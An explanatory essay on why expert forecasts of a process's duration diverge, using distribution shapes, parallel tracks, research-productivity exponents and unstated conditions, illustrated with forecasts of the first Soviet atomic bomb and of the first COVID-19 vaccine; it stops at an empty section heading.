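# Why experts looking at the same process give very different estimates of how long it will take

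## What an estimate of duration contains

Before the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need at least three months to assemble a deliverable nuclear weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated that Iran would need 15 days to make a nuclear device. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports both figures and notes that the two countries were relying on shared intelligence. It attributes the gap to different assumptions, because the American estimate covers the time until Iran has a weapon it could launch, while the Israeli estimate covers only the time until it has a rudimentary device.

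An estimate of duration is a judgement of how long an unfinished process will take to reach some event. Governments, companies and scientists make such estimates for weapons, vaccines, computers and software, and experts who have read the same evidence often end up a factor of three or ten apart. Some of that is real disagreement about the world. A good deal of it arises because a single number such as "five years" rests on at least six separate choices:

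- the start, meaning the moment from which the clock runs: today, the day someone decides to go ahead, or the day the money arrives;
- the endpoint, the event whose arrival stops the clock, such as a first device, a usable stockpile or general availability;
- the tracks, the sub-processes that must finish before the endpoint can arrive, along with a view of which one is the bottleneck, the track that sets the total duration;
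- the exchange rate, or how much extra quantity (workers, machines, doses) makes up for a given shortfall in quality;
- the conditions under which the number holds, such as full funding or no outside interference;
- the point of the probability distribution that the forecaster quotes: the earliest possible date, the most likely date or the median.

Two forecasters can agree on five of these and still publish numbers that look irreconcilable.

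### Earliest, most likely and median dates

People often overlook the last item on the list, the shape of the distribution, though it is the easiest to fix. Durations usually have a long tail on the late side rather than a symmetrical bell curve, because a project can run ten years late but can't finish before it starts. A common model for this shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve.

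A forecaster's beliefs about how long a project will take might follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The median means she thinks the project is as likely as not to finish within 5 years, and the standard deviation means that a miss by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction would be fairly ordinary. The most likely date, the peak of the curve, is 3.9 years out, but she gives the project a 31% chance of finishing by then. The average is 5.7 years. Her 80% interval runs from 2.6 years, by which she gives the project a 10% chance of finishing, to 9.5 years, by which she gives it a 90% chance.

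The "earliest possible" date is the most ambiguous. A lognormal distribution has no earliest date other than the start itself, so anyone who names one is picking a small probability, usually without saying which. Our forecaster will say 2.6 years if she means a 10% chance and 1.6 if she means a 1% chance. An official who plans against a threat has good reason to ask for the early end of the curve, while a budget office will want the late end. Reporters who then contrast "under two years" with "probably nearer ten" are treating two parts of one person's forecast as a dispute.

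### Tracks in series and in parallel

When tracks run one after another, in series, their durations add, but when they run at the same time, in parallel, only the longest determines the total. Suppose a device needs two years of fuel production, three years of design work and one year of assembly, and assembly can begin only when both fuel and design are ready. If fuel and design run in parallel, the total is four years. Design is the bottleneck in the first stage, so halving the time for fuel production would not shorten the total.

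A second forecaster might think the designers cannot start until they have fuel to test. She puts the same two tracks one after the other and gets six years, and halving the fuel time then saves a full year. The two forecasters agree on how long each track takes but disagree about whether design has to wait for fuel. *Path Convergence*, from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, holds that most work is done in sequence and that a schedule with too many parallel links may be overly aggressive.

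When a process needs several parallel tracks to finish and their durations are uncertain, the whole process can be much less likely to finish by a given date than any single track. If three tracks are independent and each has a 50% chance of finishing within five years, the probability that all three finish by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Three specialists who each follow one track can therefore each be right to estimate a 50% chance of finishing within five years, but that estimate is far too high for the whole process.

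How far does the median for the whole move? Give each track the lognormal from above. All three have finished by some date with probability one half when each has finished by it with probability p, where p³ = 0.5, which makes p about 0.79. On a bell curve that point lies 0.82 standard deviations above the middle, and 5 × e^(0.5 × 0.82) comes to about 7.5 years. The 80% interval shifts as well, from 2.6–9.5 years for one track to 4.8–12.4 years for all three. With more tracks the figures go on rising, though ever more slowly:

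| Independent parallel tracks | Chance that all finish within 5 years | Median for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 25% | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 3% | 8.8 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.6 years |

With this spread, then, the estimates of a forecaster who sees ten tracks and one who sees a single track differ by only about a factor of two, so the number of tracks does not by itself produce a tenfold gap. Wider uncertainty on each track increases the gap. With a log standard deviation of 1, the median is about 11 years for three tracks and about 22 years for ten.

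Project managers call this effect merge bias, after the "merge point" where parallel paths meet. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that must both finish before a milestone. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the milestone has a 36% chance, and adding a third test with the same odds lowers that to 22%. The same guidance describes a US Coast Guard shipbuilding schedule from February 2011 in which 57 activities led to one delivery milestone. Even if each activity had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independent of the others, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance.

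PERT (the Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a standard planning tool for decades, calculates a project's expected length and uncertainty from its longest path and ignores the others. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using it for any schedule with more than one parallel path, which covers nearly every real project. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* finds that the errors are worst when parallel paths have similar average lengths and large variances. In those cases, PERT can produce excellent odds of finishing on time when the real odds are poor.

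The other tracks add much to the total time only when they are about as long as the slowest one. If one of the three tracks has a median of 5 years and the other two have medians of 2 years, the chance that all of them finish within 5 years is about 47%, barely below the 50% for the slow track alone. A forecaster who is sure, and right, about which track is the bottleneck can therefore ignore the rest, while one who thinks all three are equally likely to be the bottleneck has to add years to the estimate.

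Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the tracks are independent, as PMI's *A balance sheet for projects* states. Real tracks share funders, suppliers, staff and governments, so they tend to run late or early together, and needing all three to finish adds less delay than it would if they were independent. If the three tracks are perfectly correlated, the chance of finishing them all within 5 years returns to 50% and the median to 5 years. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of their durations, the chance is 25% and the median is about 6.7 years. Hardly any published estimates include a correlation, though changing it can move the median by two and a half years.

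When stages run in series, correlation between them doesn't change the average total time, but it widens the range around it, because the same shortage that slows one stage slows the next. Adding up the stages' medians also slightly underestimates the median total when their durations have long upper tails. For example, three independent stages of this kind, each with a median of 5 years, have a median total of about 16 years rather than 15.

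### The exchange rate between quantity and quality

Tracks have lengths because someone has to do the work, and forecasters differ sharply over how much faster the work goes with more people, or more machines, of a lower standard. A simple formula covers the main point:

effective input = N^λ × q

N is the number of workers and q is their quality, with a first-rate worker counting as 1. The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so twice as many workers do twice the work. At lower values, doubling the workers less than doubles the work, because they duplicate one another's work, wait for one another and spend time in meetings. Economists call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. The exponent comes from the economics of research, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) defines it as the returns to scale on research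 effort at a given instant. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same exponent, caps it at 1 and describes it as a potential parallelization penalty.

For 1,000 workers of half quality, the formula gives an effective input of about 8 with λ = 0.4 and about 63 with λ = 0.7. If the job is a fixed amount of work and its pace is proportional to effective input, a job that would take one first-rate worker 100 years takes this workforce 12.6 years with the lower exponent and 1.6 years with the higher. The two forecasters' estimates differ about eightfold because they disagree about the exponent, even though they agree on the headcount, the quality of the staff and the size of the job.

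The exponent λ also determines how many more workers are needed to make up for lower quality. If quality halves, a manager must multiply the workforce by 2^(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 0.7 and 5.7 at λ = 0.4. Someone who believes λ is 0.4 will therefore expect a large, mediocre programme to be slow.

Both values are close to ones that researchers use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a λ of around 0.4 for human labour, which Erdil and his co-authors estimated from the history of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. The value also depends on the unit of research input. *GATE* measures input in dollars and, because extra money buys less than proportionally more labour, arrives at 0.14. With that value, a thousandfold rise in spending yields about 2.6 times the effective input. Two forecasters discussing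 "returns to research" could therefore give different figures for the same laboratory if one counts people and the other counts dollars.

Why has nobody settled the number? The standard model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, says that technology A improves at the rate

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where I is research input, θ is a constant and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Over a long steady stretch, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research input times λ/β. History therefore pins down the ratio and says little about either parameter alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of β = 3.1 for the aggregate economy between 1930 and 2015, on the assumption that λ = 1. Set λ at three quarters instead and β has to fall to about 2.3 to match the same record. Both versions then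 fit the past equally well. They come apart only when the number of workers jumps suddenly, and many of the hardest forecasts are about sudden jumps: a crash programme, a flood of emergency money, a new kind of worker.

Research input is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that an analyst of chess engines could count only the people on the leading projects or every researcher worldwide who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, which is enough to change the result. They also find that no available measure of input may fit the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Nobody believes this, but the finding suggests how little the data can rule out, and a forecaster who states an exponent to two decimal places is probably overstating its precision.

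The exponent λ may not be constant. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models allow arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. His counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and these steps have to happen in sequence. Trammell proposes a ceiling on how many researchers a project can use at once, which rises only as the tools for dividing and recombining work improve. A formula like N^λ × q may work well enough below the ceiling, but above it extra researchers add nothing, so the effective λ is zero. He concedes that researchers have barely studied where the ceiling lies, so for now it is another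 source of disagreement among forecasters.

The effect of quality is no easier to estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count AI researchers as their quantity multiplied by their capability, with only capability raised to a power γ (gamma). They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI models. They infer a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 by dividing the results of two separate studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. A ten-point gain on the index would then be worth 4.5 times as many AI researchers at the low end of that range and 20 times as many at the high end. A forecast that uses γ therefore has a roughly fourfold uncertainty about the effect of such a gain, in addition to any uncertainty about tracks or endpoints.

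### Conditions that go unstated

A conditional estimate applies only if a named condition is met, as in "a year, if the government decides to build." Readers take "a year" on its own as unconditional, even when the forecaster was assuming the government would decide to build.

Conditional and unconditional estimates can differ greatly even when they follow from the same beliefs. Suppose an analyst thinks a country would have a 50% chance of finishing a weapon within a year of deciding to build one, gives a 10% chance that it decides today, and rules out a decision later in the year. Her unconditional chance of a weapon within the year is 5%. She can tell one audience "about a year" and another "very unlikely this year". If two officials from different agencies each gave one of these answers, the agencies would seem to disagree.

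Estimates of how soon Iran could build a nuclear bomb differed in a similar way in June 2025. TRT World's *US, Israel differ over timeline for Iran's nuclear capability* (2025) reported an American view that Iran was at least two or three years from a deliverable bomb. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had endorsed a shorter timeline, but News-Press NOW's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025) included a condition, that Iran could get there sooner if it were to sprint. An analyst can believe both figures at once, because one is for a country that sprints and the other is for a country that does not. The following year, Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) gave a figure of around a year and said in the same sentence that Iran's leaders would first have to decide to pursue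 a weapon.

Conditions also make estimates hard to score afterwards. If the government never decides to build, nobody can judge from the absence of a weapon after a year whether "a year" was a good estimate. The condition "no outside interference" is especially awkward because a short estimate can provoke interference. A forecast of a few weeks may lead an adversary to bomb the site, and the weapon's failure to appear is then no evidence that the forecast was too short. Neither critics who count such cases as errors nor forecasters who count them as successes have the evidence to do so.

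### Disagreement that comes from different information

Experts sometimes differ because one knows something the other does not. Suppose two analysts both accept the three-track model above, with the same medians, spread and endpoint, but one has seen a report that a track is already complete. With only two tracks left, she estimates a median of 6.6 years and a 25% chance of completion within 5 years. Her colleague still estimates 7.5 years and 12.5%. If she shows him the report and he believes it, their estimates will match.

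That gives a rough test of why two estimates differ. If they converge once both sides have read the same files, the difference came from information. If they converge once both sides state the same start, endpoint, condition and point on the curve, the two sides never disagreed about the process. If a gap remains after both steps, they disagree about tracks or exchange rates, and more reading may not help. Forecasters who prefer λ = 0.4 and those who prefer λ = 0.7 can study the same history of Stockfish together and still disagree as much as before.

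In real cases, experts can differ both in the evidence they have and in how they interpret it. According to CSIS, the Americans and the Israelis drew different conclusions from shared material before the strikes. Afterwards they may also have relied on different evidence. Mossad reportedly had operatives on the ground, while the Americans perhaps gave more weight to satellite images and seismic data. Agencies can interpret even the same evidence differently, because one that trusts its own agents will discount a photograph that another treats as decisive. Better evidence can also raise a forecaster's confidence without changing the median estimate. Confidence here means the quality of the evidence behind the judgement, as distinct from the likelihood of the event. Two forecasters may therefore both estimate "one year" even though one knows much more than the other.

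## How soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. During those years, American generals, scientists and intelligence officers had tried to predict when this would happen. Their estimates ranged from two to 20 years, and nearly everyone who gave a date put it too late. According to the historian Houghton in *(W)Archives* (2014), President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build a bomb.

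### Groves and the scientists

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. In three months of 1945 he gave three different estimates, which Gordin quotes from the records in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much security it sacrificed. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20, if it worked in complete secrecy.

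Groves attached a different condition to each answer, so the answers need not contradict one another. His September answer could mean eight years (1953) if industry had to wait for the science, or five years (1950) if both could proceed in parallel. The five-year reading was only about a year off. The condition of great secrecy does less to explain the error in his November estimate, because the Soviet Union did work that way and still finished in four years.

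Many of the physicists who had worked under Groves expected a Soviet bomb sooner. They had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos, where the Americans had designed their bomb. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. In 1946, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz assessed several countries' incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting points and access to uranium, and estimated five years.

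Other scientists agreed with Groves. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote the same year that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", a prediction he later called a bad guess. Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and that these were less accurate.

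| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Date implied for a first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, assuming a major effort | September 1945 | 1950 or 1953 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves, assuming complete secrecy | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

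### The case for industry as the bottleneck

Both camps thought Soviet scientists could master the physics within a few years. Groves, an engineer who had also built the Pentagon, believed the hard part would come afterwards, in the factories.

American executives encouraged him in this. Houghton found records of what they told Groves and the Interim Committee, the group planning post-war nuclear policy, in May and June 1945. An official of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, said the Soviets would not live long enough to build another. DuPont's president estimated "at least four or five years", assuming that they already had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought that, with captured German specialists, they would need at least three years to get a different kind of plant, which enriched uranium, into full operation. The vice president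 of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a third kind of plant. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee came to believe that America had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities.

These plants were alternatives, and a country needs only one source of fuel for a first bomb. The date therefore depended on the quickest route, not the slowest, as it would if all of them had to be finished. Union Carbide's ten-year estimate mattered only if the other routes would take even longer. The Soviets took the plutonium route. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), written after the test, inferred that a Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. That was a little over three years after the executives spoke, so even the DuPont president's estimate was too long.

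Groves still held to his view in June 1948, when he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

### The case for uranium ore

Groves also had a secret reason for his 20-year estimate. Through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American purchasing body, he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Few other forecasters knew this. The argument was weak because it counted only known uranium, and hardly anyone had prospected for uranium before the war, when it had few uses beyond yellow pigment. Houghton attributes Groves's estimate solely to his view of Soviet industry, while Gordin also cites the ore supply. How much weight Groves gave to each is unclear from the surviving testimony.

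*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how analysts in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates could not see inside Soviet laboratories, so they turned to things they thought they could measure. They focused on uranium ore, which seemed ideal because geologists had surveyed the Soviet Union before the war. The West had ore that was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of processing equipment.

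A government can make up for low-grade ore by mining and processing more of it. A tonne of uranium takes two tonnes of rich ore, or 50 to 100 tonnes of poor ore. Geologists cannot tell from a survey how much a government will give up to process the extra rock. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA was still reporting that the Soviets were developing ways to exploit poor ores on a scale it could not estimate.

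Analysts had a strong hint that their ore figures were wrong. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is used in refining uranium. By mid-January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made only three to five tons a year. Analysts calculated that this was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate the Soviets would have used up in under four years all the ore the CIA thought they had, which was 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserves.

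Either the calcium was a poor guide or the ore estimate was too low. The analysts trusted the ore estimate and concluded in June 1947 that the Soviet programme was going badly. But the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains since at least 1946, and the West had no direct evidence of them.

Analysts also discounted other evidence because they trusted the ore figures. They knew that German specialists were refining uranium near Moscow, but judged that the lack of good ore cancelled out any advantage from German help or espionage. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had passed on a great deal of information, which saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr (2009). Groves knew more about this spying than any other forecaster, but he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

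### The CIA's dates

The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to Truman that July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. An interagency committee repeated both dates on 1 July 1949. The CIA repeated them on 24 August, five days before the first Soviet test, and again on 20 September, three days before Truman announced it. Steury concludes that more analysis made the projections "more precise but less accurate".

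Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, defended the agency's record before Congress that October by saying its estimate was off by "a few months", measured from mid-1950. Senator Brian McMahon, who chaired the hearing, then read out the date the agency had considered most probable, which was almost four years too late.

How surprised the CIA should have been depends on what probability its analysts meant when they called a bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible". If the time to a first bomb is modeled as lognormal, with a median of five years from July 1948 (mid-1953), a 10% chance by mid-1950 implies about a 2% chance by the end of August 1949. A 1% chance by mid-1950 implies a chance of about one in 10,000 by the end of August 1949.

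British intelligence agreed with the Americans that ore was the limit but gave a different date, forecasting in July 1948 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by January 1951. That was half a year later than the American estimate if the British meant the earliest possible date, and two and a half years earlier than the American estimate if they meant the most probable date.

### A first bomb and a stockpile

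A country needs a limited amount of uranium for its first bomb, but each additional bomb takes more ore, so a shortage that barely delays the first can still limit the stockpile for years. The CIA's revisions support this. By July 1948 its analysts had decided that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought. They raised their estimate of the stockpile but left both dates for the first bomb unchanged. If a shortage of ore had been delaying the first bomb, larger reserves should have made those dates earlier.

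The new stockpile figures were at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, and at most 50 if it came in 1950. Both work out at about ten bombs a year, counting to the middle of 1955. The analysts apparently assumed a fixed production rate and varied only the start date.

A year later, ore was no longer part of the reasoning about the earliest date. In a State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson explained that a shortage of heavy water would prevent the Soviets from having a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied only on heavy-water reactors. The estimate's earliest date of mid-1950 allowed for other methods. Ore still mattered for the long-run projection, and Arneson based the 1957 stockpile on a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal. The estimators now credited the Soviets with 1,325 to 2,150 tons of ore in stock, up from 514 two years earlier, but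 their most probable date for a first bomb was still mid-1953.

Heavy water also turned out to be the wrong constraint. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the plutonium for the first test came from a reactor that used graphite instead. Arneson had written that there were not even rumours of suitable Soviet graphite, though he did not rule out a graphite reactor.

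*Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim*, a newspaper report from 1 August 1949 held by Papers Past, also distinguishes between a first bomb and a stockpile. It quotes a *New York Times* correspondent who expected no Soviet bomb before 1952 and then five more years to build up stocks. The long estimates are much more accurate when judged by when the Soviets had a stockpile. According to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The Soviet test, however, had led the CIA to expect faster progress. In an April 1950 estimate held by the National Security Archive, its analysts expected about 100 Soviet bombs during 1953.

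### Whether the short estimates chose the right track

Szilard, Bethe and Seitz made more accurate estimates than Groves. Groves was probably right that industry and materials would cause most of the delay, but he greatly overestimated how long that part of the work would take. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians did most to slow the bomb builders, who had started on the physics in the middle of the war. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, a much weaker source, the Soviet team scheduled two and a half years, and trouble with the plutonium reactor added another 18 months.

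Groves judged the Soviets by the quality of their engineers and factories, and he underestimated how far Stalin could make up for quality with quantity. Stalin could turn the whole economy towards the bomb at the expense of an impoverished population, send prospectors across Central Asia, and carry off factories from Central and Eastern Europe. In his October range, Groves had allowed five years for a country that made an all-out effort, but he did not expect the Soviet Union to be able to make one.

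Gordin therefore thinks the physicists were right partly by accident. State terror could speed up mining and construction but not physics, so an estimate based on the physics was the closest. This is a little unfair to Bethe and Seitz, who did consider uranium and technology. Their date was also about two years late, and spying may have saved the Soviets roughly that much time. Without it, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, almost exactly when they and Szilard had predicted.

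A single outcome gives limited evidence about which forecaster was better. Suppose three forecasters in 1945 had medians of five, eight and 20 years, each with the log standard deviation of 0.5 used earlier. The first would have given a 33% chance of a bomb within four years, the second 8% and the third less than 0.1%. The test is strong evidence against the 20-year forecast, but it is only weak evidence for five years over eight, because a duration of four years is only about 2.4 times as probable under the five-year forecast.

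The popularity of the "five years" estimate did little to support it. Gordin finds people giving that figure in 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present, and often with different endpoints in mind: a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Estimates also followed institutional interests. The Air Force, which would carry American atomic bombs, favoured short timelines, and the Navy, which feared becoming irrelevant, favoured long ones. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book, names the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right, but the Air Force had reason to give a short estimate whatever the evidence.

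### How historians explain the failure

Copying the American timetable cannot account for most of the CIA's error in predicting the first Soviet test. Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had, and Steury also thinks American experience gave the CIA a poor timetable. But in June 1947, CIA analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, with a small pilot reactor, and would now proceed at the American pace. The Americans had needed 31 months from there to their first test, which put the Soviet test in January 1950, only four months after the real date. The analysts treated this as the worst case and went on to predict 1953. Steury attributes the later dates to their belief that shortages of ore and equipment would hold the Soviets back.

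Willard Machle, the CIA's own head of scientific intelligence, reached a similar view within a week of Truman's announcement. He complained that the estimates of Soviet ore rested entirely on geological reasoning from pre-war data. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris for the neglect of the Bitterfeld reports. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have distrusted information from spies. He also suggests that inattention may have played a part, since none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

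Another explanation concerns when the Soviet programme began. Time's *Science* column covered a study by two analysts at RAND, a research organisation working for the Air Force, who argued that the Soviet test astonished Americans because they thought the work had begun only after the war. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in April 1940, and Time reported the analysts' judgement that Soviet nuclear physics was by then as advanced as any other country's. After the test, the CIA dated the start of the programme to 1943. Counted from that year, the bomb took about six years, rather than the four counted from 1945, though the wartime work was on a small scale.

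Historians also disagree about whether better organisation would have improved the estimates. In the *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, Gallagher and Rovner dispute Houghton's argument that central control of atomic intelligence makes assessments more accurate. They blame the exclusion of outside scientists from government after the war. But the CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Outside advice would have helped only if the government had asked the right people, because Bethe and Seitz would have brought the estimate forward to 1951, while Compton and Oppenheimer would have left it unchanged or pushed it back.

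## How long a COVID-19 vaccine would take, 2020

The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Estimates made that spring had ranged from three months to more than a decade. As with the Soviet bomb, many of the people closest to the work gave dates that were too late. This time the stages of the work and most of the forecasts are public, so it is easier to tell which estimates were wrong and which were answers to a different question.

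### The range in spring 2020

On 2 March, President Trump suggested on camera that a vaccine could be ready in three to four months. Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute for infectious disease research, immediately corrected him, saying it would take a year to a year and a half. *The timetable for a coronavirus vaccine is 18 months*, a CNN report carried by KVIA that spring, traces the often-repeated estimate of "12 to 18 months" to this exchange.

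Fauci explained his estimate to senators the next day, in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *An Emerging Disease Threat* (2021). He said volunteers would receive a first candidate vaccine within six weeks to two months. Showing that it was safe would take three months or more, and a further trial would have to show that it worked. The first two steps add up to about five months, so his estimate allowed another seven to 13 months before a vaccine was ready for deployment.

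People who had made vaccines thought this was too fast. Paul Offit, co-inventor of a rotavirus vaccine, called it "ridiculously optimistic". Peter Hotez, whose team had developed a SARS vaccine, thought it might happen if everything went right. In Business Insider's *A growing chorus of experts are deeply skeptical we'll have a coronavirus* (2020), Geoffrey Porges, a biotechnology analyst who had once worked on vaccines, gave less than a 20% chance of an effective, widely available vaccine in 2021 and only a 50% chance by 2023. Virus researchers in general were more hopeful. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports a May 2020 survey of more than 1,000 of them, most of whom thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. Experience of making vaccines seems to have led people to give longer estimates.

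Past vaccine timelines supported the sceptics. Akpan (2020), in *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year*, reports that the fastest vaccine on record, against mumps, took four years from the collection of viral samples to licensing in 1967. The Ebola vaccine took about five years, and Offit's own vaccine took 26. PolitiFact put the usual wait at 10 to 15 years, which would have meant a vaccine between 2030 and 2035, counting from January 2020. One leading candidate also relied on messenger RNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. In nearly 30 years, that technology had never produced a working vaccine for a human disease.

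But the historical figures include long waits for funding. Hotez's SARS vaccine was ready for trials in 2016, 13 years after the epidemic, and went no further because his team could not find money. The usual ten-year estimate was conditional on ordinary funding and urgency, and neither condition held in 2020.

The short estimates also had an unstated condition. In Bloomberg's *Coronavirus Vaccine in 18 Months?*, Michael Kinch, a former drug developer, complained of a "built-in assumption that there will be a vaccine", when HIV still had none after more than 30 years. Porges allowed for failure. If, for example, he gave a 30% chance that no vaccine would ever work, his 50% chance of a vaccine by 2023 would become 71% assuming that one eventually worked, and his 20% for 2021 would become 29%. That would close some of the gap between his estimates and Fauci's, but not most of it. However, Fauci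 had told the senators that there was no guarantee, and PBS reported that in May he called a vaccine within one to two years "more likely than not".

### Which stages overlapped

Vaccine developers usually work one step at a time, finishing laboratory and animal studies, running three phases of trials in people, submitting the results to a regulator and only then manufacturing on a large scale. Phase 1 tests safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 extends this to a few hundred at most, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands or tens of thousands.

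GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how vaccine development changed at the six companies in the US government's programme of that name. At least half of them were able to begin giving their vaccines to volunteers before finishing certain animal studies, partly because they already knew the underlying technology. One company could draw on more than ten earlier toxicology studies. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. Officials at one company said they spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before moving on, instead of the usual six months.

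All six ran small trials and collected early data on safety and immune response before enrolling thousands of people. However, they paid for the next stage without waiting for full results from the previous one. A company that waits avoids spending heavily on a phase 3 trial of a vaccine that would fail phase 2.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also accepted a shorter safety follow-up for the emergency authorisations of December 2020, with a median of two months instead of the six months or more it typically sees before granting a full licence. Most adverse events appear within about six weeks.

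The simplest way to save time was to start manufacturing early. Fauci told reporters on 26 March that nobody should have to wait another six months for doses once a vaccine was shown to work. The companies therefore made doses while the trials were still running, knowing that a failed trial would make the doses worthless.

At a Senate hearing that September, the chairman said that making doses that might prove worthless risked taxpayers' money, not safety, according to Rev's *Fauci, Redfield COVID-19 Senate Testimony Transcript September 23* (2020). Most of the contracts described in GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) did put taxpayers' money at risk. Moderna received $430 million for trials and development, then $1.2 billion for 100 million doses, in instalments that did not depend on authorisation. The government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but would pay only on delivery and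 only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine, so it would have owed Pfizer nothing if the vaccine had failed.

Pfizer's vaccine, developed without advance payments from the US government, was the first to be authorised, a week ahead of Moderna's. Such payments therefore did not determine the date of the first authorisation, though a guaranteed sale of 100 million doses must have made it easier for Pfizer to take the financial risk. The advance payments did more to increase the number of doses and to protect against the failure of any one company.

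By a rough estimate, the faster review between phases saved about five months, making doses during the trials saved about six, and the shorter follow-up saved about four. Without those savings, the 11 months would have been about 26. Emily Erbelding, a colleague of Fauci's, told CNN that researchers usually like to follow volunteers for at least a year in each phase. Doing that in the first two phases would bring the total close to four years, about the same as the mumps record.

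That still leaves at least six of the usual ten years, which were taken up by failed candidates, searches for money and epidemics that ended too soon. A forecaster who started from ten years and subtracted only the time saved within the stages would have expected to wait about seven.

### How infection rates set the length of the final trials

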